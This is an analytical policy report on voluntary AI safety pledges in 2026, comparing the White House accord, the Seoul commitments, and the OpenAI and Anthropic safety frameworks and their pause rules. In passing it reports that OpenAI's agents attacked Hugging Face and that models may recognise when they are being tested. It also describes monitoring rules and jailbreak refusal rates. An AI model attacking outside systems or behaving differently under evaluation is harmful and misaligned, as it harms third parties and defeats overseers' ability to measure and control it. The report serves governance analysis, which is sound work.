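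No one outside the companies has the job of enforcing the pledges. The board committee doesn't count, because it is part of the company. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but not the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency.

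The signatories left open the possibility of turning the measures into law one day, but Trump continues to oppose federal legislation on AI.

The government had shown a few months earlier that it could halt a deployment. In June 2026 it put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which effectively took them off the market (Fortune, 2026). It then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available again. The government used its discretion under binding law and didn't rely on any pledge, and the accord gave it no new power of this kind.

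### The deadlines agreed in December

The September text had no dates. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Officials from this task force met the six companies on 3 December, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and agreed on a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines for each company:

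| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check whether it is keeping to the accord |

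None of these dates had arrived by early December 2026, so it is too soon to say whether the companies will meet them.

The timetable is an improvement, because outsiders can at least find out whether a company has hired an auditor. But it sets no date by which the auditor must finish, as Stan points out. It also sets no time limit for fixing what the auditor finds, and no common date for having the full set of controls in place, since each company announces its own timeline. The commitment to a board review is weaker still, because companies only "will aim" to hold it by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is only a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor, so a committee could easily meet on time but before the audit is finished.

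### The argument over self-regulation and auditors

Supporters of the accord see its looseness as an advantage. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves questions unanswered. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei and Zuckerberg were more cautious, each calling it a start.

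There is a reasonable case for flexibility, because nobody yet knows the best way to audit a frontier model, and companies may learn more by trying different methods than by all following one official checklist. Wang and colleagues, who criticise the 2023 pledge, accept that voluntary measures let companies experiment and pursue goals other than minimising their legal risk. Trump's own argument was that it is "very hard" for an outsider to get into such complex models. If he is right, that is also a problem for the accord, because its third layer depends on outside auditors.

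The most specific criticism concerns those auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Customers might still take a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent checks on the auditors' work.

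Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so such rules would probably bring it business and keep out cheaper rivals. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another firm that sells audits, makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He acknowledges that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Their commercial interest is a reason to be wary of the remedies they propose, but not of the complaint itself, since anyone can read the page and see that the definitions are missing.

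Financial auditing shows why auditors' independence needs rules. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there, which gave it a strong reason to keep the client happy. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred audit firms from selling many other services to the public companies they audit and created a board to inspect the auditors. The accord neither sets such limits on AI auditors nor creates a body to inspect them, although Illinois law will require independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

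People who don't sell audits also have doubts. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. If so, even a good audit standard would need frequent revision, which is a reason to keep it out of statute but not a reason to have no standard.

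Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejects the whole approach. Duball quotes him telling NPR that only "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

### What a pledge can still do

Even a weak pledge gives outsiders a standard to measure a company against. Without the 2023 text, Wang and colleagues would have had to invent their 30 indicators, and companies could have dismissed the results as someone else's idea of good conduct. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges be more precise, fit each company's role and allow public verification, for instance through a report six months after signing. The 2026 accord fits companies' roles better because it is aimed at frontier models. It does worse on verification because none of its four commitments requires a company to publish anything,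 so a team trying to score compliance in 2028 might find very little public evidence.

The accord could also produce records that matter in court, because a board committee that reviews compliance will normally keep minutes. In 2019 the Supreme Court of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell Creameries after contaminated ice cream killed three people. The board's minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety. Directors who have read an auditor's warning about a model would struggle to claim later that they didn't know about the problem. However, such cases are difficult to win because the shareholder has to show bad faith, and they come after the harm.

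A regulator can also check a company's conduct against its public promises. In 2011 the FTC accused Google of deceiving users when it launched Buzz, a social network. One of the charges was that Google had claimed to follow the principles of a voluntary privacy framework between the United States and the EU while breaking them. Google settled without paying a fine but accepted a binding order that included outside privacy assessments for 20 years. In 2012 it paid $22.5 million to settle a charge that it had violated the order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser.

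A similar case over the accord would need a definite statement that turned out to be false, such as "We have hired an external auditor." It would be much harder to bring a case against a company that said only that it would "aim" to hold a board meeting. The FTC would also have to be willing to act against companies that the president trusts to police themselves. State attorneys general can use their own consumer-protection laws without his approval.

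## The Seoul commitments and the companies' safety frameworks

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, between the two White House pledges, many of the same companies made a promise that went further than either. They agreed to decide in advance how much risk was too much, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that limit. The British and South Korean governments announced this pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, with 16 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral of France, Zhipu of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

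### The wording of the promise

Each company agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its frontier models. According to the UK government's press release, the frameworks would set out when severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable", and what companies would do to stay below those thresholds. In the most extreme circumstances, a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

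The Seoul commitments come closer to a stop rule than any other international pledge on AI. They clearly call for a company to halt development as well as deployment, and they imply that it can resume only when its mitigations work. But each company decides the rest for itself.

The press release doesn't specify who decides that a risk is intolerable. *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, describes the thresholds as those at which a company's risks would be "deemed by it" to be intolerable, so the company decides. Companies promised to take input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", but nobody they consult has a veto. The company also chooses how to measure the risk and judges whether its mitigations can keep the risk down. That last judgement gives the company a lot of discretion,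 because a company that expects to have a fix next month hasn't conceded that it cannot manage the risk.

Publishing a framework was the easiest part of the pledge to check, and companies were supposed to do it before the next summit, in France in early 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) lists twelve companies that had published one and six that had signed the pledge but not published: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The pledge carried no penalty for failing to publish.

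### How OpenAI's framework works

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, before Seoul. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying its thresholds in September 2026. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm and sets two capability thresholds for each:

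| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal alone |
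| AI self-improvement | The model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | The model fully automates AI research; one sign would be a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deploying it. At Critical it needs safeguards during development as well, and until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, the instruction is to "halt further development". That is a stop rule, though it doesn't work automatically. OpenAI decides in this order:

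1. Staff run automated tests. For each test, OpenAI has fixed a score in advance that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold.
2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's own leaders, which can ask for deeper testing, including by outside specialists.
3. The group determines whether the model has crossed the threshold, using "holistic judgment" of all the evidence as well as the scores.
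4. It assesses the safeguards and recommends deployment, further tests or stronger safeguards.
5. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation.
6. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The leadership therefore accepts whatever risk remains after the safeguards. It can also decide without the advisory group, whose members it appoints. The board's power to reverse a decision is a real check, but the board is part of the company, so the promise to halt fails this report's test of enforceability.

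OpenAI's arrangements for measuring risk are in dispute. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguard requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm what happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to back that up. The public notice is valuable because outsiders would at least learn that the standard had dropped. But staying more protective than the competitor would be easy if the competitor had almost no safeguards.

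### The first Critical model

OpenAI had to apply the Critical threshold in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. It paused internal work on Astra except where that work already met new, stricter security requirements.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until 28 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, the first model it had put at that level, and judged the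 model's safeguards sufficient for release.

The evidence for the Critical rating was strong. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The evidence on the safeguards is harder to judge. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, a large improvement on the 59% refused by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also has other protections, including monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. But the framework sets no passing score, so outsiders can't tell whether 91.5% is enough.

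It's also unclear whether OpenAI followed its own stop rule. In 2025 it had specified no safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, as the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting it in mid-August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Meanwhile, some training and testing of Astra continued under the stricter controls.

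On a strict reading, OpenAI should have halted all development of Astra until it had written the Critical standard. On a looser reading, the duty to halt began only when OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, and it considered the safeguards ready by the time it announced that conclusion. OpenAI may have needed those weeks to gather evidence. Still, a developer that chooses when to make the finding can avoid the duty to halt by waiting until it considers its safeguards ready.

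The threshold was not the only cause of the slowdown either. OpenAI began the two-week pause after its agents attacked Hugging Face, an attack that did not involve Astra. Still, OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that the new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

One of the new monitoring rules is closer to an automatic halt than anything in the framework. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under the framework, by contrast, a model stops only if someone decides that it should. The rule is also much easier to obey because it applies to a single activity and not to a whole model.

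### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other developers' promises to halt are mostly weaker than OpenAI's. Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on whether it contains a clear policy to pause development when safeguards fall short. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored highest, at 50% each. The other eight companies, including Google DeepMind, scored 25% or less.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. It links them to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the risk or the harm, and it lists safeguards that the company's response "may include". The previous version described one threshold for AI research more exactly, as a substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", over the rates of 2020 to 2024, while version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal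 councils with "appropriate governance function", and it may now weigh a model's added risk against what competitors have released. Its security provisions are more precise than OpenAI's because they tie capability levels to an outside scale of protection against theft.

Meta's promise is firmer but seldom applies. Meta commits to stopping development if mitigations fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios. A model doesn't meet this condition if another available model could do the same damage.

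xAI has the opposite problem. It names a quantity of harm, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but promises only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system whose risks are "material and unjustifiable". Its draft framework of February 2025 also contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and the final framework, published in August, left them out.

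### What two studies found

Stelling and colleagues work with SaferAI, a group that rates companies' risk management. They assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion, with quotations and reasons. Two researchers did the first scoring and two more reviewed it.

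Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to proceed with a model, but they were much worse at explaining what would make them decide against it. None expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, and none scored above 10% on measurable limits for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development.

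The totals are low partly because the benchmark, which SaferAI developed itself and calls aspirational, is demanding. The scores also measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. A score can therefore be too high for a company that breaks a commitment, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without publishing the test results it had promised, or too low for one with good procedures it has not disclosed. The findings on wording are the most reliable because anyone can check them against the documents.

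*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines a single framework using affordance theory, which studies what an object makes easy, difficult or impossible for its users. The paper classifies what OpenAI's text requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or merely allows for the company's leadership, its advisory group and the board's safety committee. It also compares the framework's coverage with a catalogue of 24 categories of AI risk.

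An analysis of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework found that it requests some evaluation in three of 24 risk categories and requires none. The framework lets the chief executive reject or bypass the advisory group's recommendations and gives the group no way to block a decision. The analysis also found that the framework encourages the deployment of models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm, because OpenAI had dropped that label, saying the label played no part in its work.

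The finding about the chief executive is the strongest, since it follows directly from OpenAI's own words. The finding about the "Medium" label goes too far, because dropping a label that triggered no safeguards doesn't obviously encourage anything. The general conclusion that the framework requires nothing rests partly on its being "nothing more than a PDF file", an objection that applies to any voluntary policy, however well written. A law can make such a policy enforceable, as California's now does by allowing fines when a developer breaks its own framework.

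*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the thresholds as still largely qualitative or based on capability. Its example is "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, which identifies the right concern but is too vague to enforce consistently.

### The case for discretion

Developers have two main reasons for keeping these decisions open. A threshold fixed in advance may be wrong, and a company that obeys one may lose out to less careful rivals. Stelling and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum has made the second argument.

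There is good evidence that capability scores are an unreliable basis for halting development. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, point out that capability tests can show that a model has an ability but not how likely it is to harm anyone. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, and the best ones eventually reach the maximum score. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the test material in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. A rule that halted development at a particular score on the old test could have stopped the wrong model.

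This is a reason to be flexible about whether a model has crossed a threshold, but not about what happens next. Once xAI has found a system's risks to be "material and unjustifiable", uncertainty about measurement can't explain why it only "may" shut the system down. Companies can also correct a bad threshold openly. In 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, it published its reasons at length, whereas Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes that xAI and Google DeepMind made.

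The argument about rivals is partly right, because one more model with a dangerous capability adds less risk when that capability is already widely available. But when companies measure themselves against each other, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. If a developer with poor safeguards released a model that could carry out one of Meta's catastrophic scenarios, Meta's next model would no longer "uniquely" enable that scenario, so Meta's promise to stop would no longer cover it. OpenAI's conditions would slow such a decline but not prevent it, because OpenAI could still lower its own standard part of the way to a rival's. If several companies each added a small amount of risk, the total could be large.

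OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that a leading developer can hold back some of its training for a few weeks without serious harm. The fear of losing to rivals is a much more convincing objection to a halt of a year. But that fear is a reason for a common limit that applies to every developer at once, like the one on the stock exchange, whereas the Seoul signatories each agreed to set their own.

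## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. It promised to stop training or releasing more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind the risks. It dropped that promise in February 2026. That November, it told investors that it had met the policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which by then didn't require a halt. Less than three weeks later, it announced several delays that the policy didn't require.

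### The policy of 2023

Anthropic wanted a policy for dangers that didn't exist yet but could appear quickly as models improved. It settled on if-then commitments: if a model passed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards. It sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely copying the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs:

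- ASL-1 was for systems that pose no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program.
- ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities that gave little practical help beyond a search engine. Anthropic put its own models of the time here.
- ASL-3 was for models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that can act on their own to a limited degree.
- ASL-4 and above were for later models. Anthropic left these levels largely undefined because it didn't yet know what safeguards they would need.

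Anthropic promised to test its models regularly for signs of the next level. If it couldn't meet that level's safety requirements in time, it would pause training or delay deployment until it could.

Anthropic's policy was close to a complete stop rule, with tests, limits, a required action and a condition for starting again. Its weak point was that Anthropic itself ran the tests, judged the results and would have carried out the halt. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic could also loosen the restrictions after consulting governments. Its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

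People at Anthropic publicly described the promise as a real constraint. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said at the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023 that if a model showed certain dangerous capabilities, Anthropic would not deploy it or train more powerful ones until safeguards were in place. A month earlier, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had argued in a forum post called "RSPs are pauses done right" that such policies were a better route to a pause than demanding an immediate stop, because they set out when to stop and when to resume. Both men described the text fairly, but someone who heard their summaries without reading the amendment clause could easily have thought the promise more permanent than it was.

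### Looser rules in 2024 and 2025

Before the promise ended in 2026, Anthropic loosened several of the rules around it. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists most of these changes.

The biggest changes came in October 2024. Until then, a model that could survive and copy itself without human help would automatically have needed stronger safeguards. Anthropic turned that threshold into a "checkpoint" that only prompted more testing. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and instead required its staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, and dropped a fixed safety margin between the models it had tested and the threshold. A new footnote allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

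In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before it built models at the level below. That May, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand, and it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

Anthropic gave plausible reasons for most of these changes. For example, fixed tests can miss new dangers, and Anthropic's best tests kept changing. On insiders, it argued that the main biological danger was many people using an unguarded model, and that a trick for bypassing the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. Still, a company invites suspicion when it narrows a standard in the month it first has to meet it. The changes also left more to Anthropic's judgement, which made it harder for anyone else to say that the company had crossed a threshold.

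Even so, the policy did some good. Anthropic says that having to meet the ASL-3 standard pushed it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. The rule was meant to work this way, by using the threat of a pause to get safeguards built in time.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed the unconditional promise. Anthropic no longer committed itself to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic (2026) introduced several things in its place:

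- The policy now has two lists of safeguards. One contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies, and the other what it thinks the whole industry should do.
- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress and says that these are not "hard commitments".
- Every three to six months, a Risk Report assesses the danger from Anthropic's models and explains whether their benefits justify it.
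- Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances.
- A few commitments, some of which still include delays, depend on what competitors do.

The roadmap has produced results that outsiders can follow. One goal, due by 1 January 2027, was to match or beat all the outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty scheme at finding ways around its biological and chemical safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, after building an automated system and comparing it with several months of bounties. If Anthropic had missed the date, it could still have gone on training models as before.

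The two lists differ most at the point where AI can automate AI research, which is where Anthropic expects the most danger. Under the industry list, a developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including hostile states and its own chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by stealing or misusing its models. Anthropic's list for itself contains ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development, alignment assessments, better testing of its safeguards and published risk reports. Anthropic expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but says it can't, on its own, guarantee that AI this advanced will be safe.

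### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic admitted that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, and gave biology as an example. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends.

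This is a real problem, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic had to drop the promise. When Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. Anthropic says the ambiguity mainly weakened its case that other companies and governments should act.

Anthropic's points about regulation and competition explain more. It had hoped governments would be helping by the time models reached the higher levels, because one company might be unable to provide some safeguards alone. Instead, federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research institute, that describes SL5, RAND's highest security standard, as "currently not possible". A company that promises to pause until it meets a standard like that may be promising to stop for years. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by defining ASL-4 and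 ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply, and it deserves some credit for not doing so. But SL5 is an extreme example. In its current industry list, Anthropic asks for security roughly at SL4, one level lower, for automated research.

Like other developers, Anthropic worries about less careful rivals. It adds that a careful developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise because of a problem it expected. The policy effects it lists do not include a halt, which could have shown what a developer would lose by pausing.

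### Whether the promise ever bound anyone

techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* calls the pause the one commitment that actually bound the company, and complains that it was gone before Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. A harsher charge is that a promise its maker can delete was never binding in the first place. Tom Bowman made much the same objection to Homeland Security's waivers.

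The harsher charge is correct about enforcement. Under the policy, no customer, regulator or court could make Anthropic pause, and the company's board could repeal the promise through the policy's own procedure. Anthropic followed that procedure when it repealed the promise, and so broke no rule.

The promise had some effect. For more than two years it gave Anthropic's staff a reason to finish safeguards on time, and the company had to withdraw it publicly and explain why. That was a burden, though a small one compared with a long pause. Anthropic says it restructured the policy "before we reach these higher levels", so the promise ended just as it was becoming harder to keep.

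### The delays that remain, and who can change them

Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, still requires a delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automating AI research.

In the first case, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. But the duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, even if its own model is no safer.

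In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument of the same kind. Anthropic must then delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. This duty does not apply if even one of those competitors cannot make such an argument.

Anthropic decides whether either situation has arisen. It acknowledges that it often won't have enough information and will have to use its best judgement. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves it free to halt at any time but doesn't oblige it to.

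The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust, so the Trust has no veto. Anthropic doesn't have to publish the new text until the day it takes effect. It has issued nine versions, five of them between February and July 2026.

The Trust has other powers. It can request an outside review of a risk report, and the reviewers need its approval. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that rivals pose anyway, both the board and the Trust have to approve the risk report. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the Trust also generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's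 October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

Outsiders have less power. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. Employees can report violations anonymously, and at least 200 of them see each risk report in full. Where laws such as California's impose duties that go beyond the policy or differ from it, Anthropic covers them in separate documents, so a state can't necessarily enforce a promise made in the policy.

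### The threshold that Anthropic met in November

Anthropic can meet its threshold for automated AI research in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has several conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the baseline rate.
2. That rate is also twice the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.
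3. AI's part in research or engineering is plausibly a substantial cause.
4. If the trend continues, progress seems likely to speed up further.

Doubling means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that more computing power and better algorithms each improve models threefold in a normal year, or ninefold together. Two normal years would then bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so Anthropic would have to see about that much in one year.

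Anthropic has had trouble with this definition and revised it in April and July 2026. The July change clarified that the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI.

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, saw the private version and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. A figure this close to the threshold can be very hard to interpret. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

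Outsiders can't settle the matter for themselves. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

Anthropic then changed its position in a series of securities filings, which Zinner compares. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace of progress and on the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current models. In its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic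 had concluded that this model didn't meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

These statements are compatible, since one is about a model and the other about a trend. It also makes sense to act on expectations, because a company that waits for benchmark results may find the acceleration already well under way. Investors can sue over important errors or omissions in such a filing, so Anthropic has a reason to be accurate. It also has a reason to disclose a risk early, so the filing isn't proof that the acceleration will come. Anthropic didn't tell investors which future models it had in mind or when it expected them.

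Version 3.4 doesn't require a delay when Anthropic meets this threshold. It calls for the security, monitoring, alignment and testing work on Anthropic's own list, and for risk reports with outside review. Outside review is strictly required only if a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important evidence. If no current model counts as highly capable, this requirement may not apply yet.

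The first of the two remaining delay rules covers models Anthropic is about to develop, so it could in principle have applied. But Anthropic would have needed clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, and Amodei wrote the same month that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would report further.

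The same finding could have had a very different result under the 2025 policy, which set a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress and required safeguards once it was reached. Anthropic was still committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so it would have had to show that its safeguards were good enough or stop.

### The pauses that no threshold required

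In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing it down. He proposed legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken on its own.

Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers against misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

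Anthropic had also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. This delay was separate from the release pause, which held back models that already existed, though Johnson's article treats the two as one event. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. He called the delay proactive and said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused it. Anthropic might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

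The last step was a trial waiting period. Whenever Anthropic trains a model that moves the frontier forward, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve the capabilities of later ones.

| What Anthropic announced in November 2026 | What version 3.4 required |
|---|---|
| It had met the threshold for automated AI research | Security, monitoring, alignment and testing work, with risk reports; no automatic delay |
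| It had paused general releases to improve its classifiers | Classifiers for biological and chemical misuse at least as robust as its first ones; no higher standard for more capable models |
| It had limited internal use of a frontier model | An account of its monitoring and the remaining risk in its reports; no limit on use |
| It had delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | Nothing, unless one of the two rules about competitors applied |
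| It would try a 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research | Nothing |

The release pause comes closest to something in the policy. If the classifiers had become weaker than Anthropic's first ones, releasing a model with them would have broken the company's plan. But Amodei described a higher standard that Anthropic thought newer models needed, and the policy doesn't define one. The policy also has no threshold for cyberattacks, so if those were the concern, the decision was entirely Anthropic's own.

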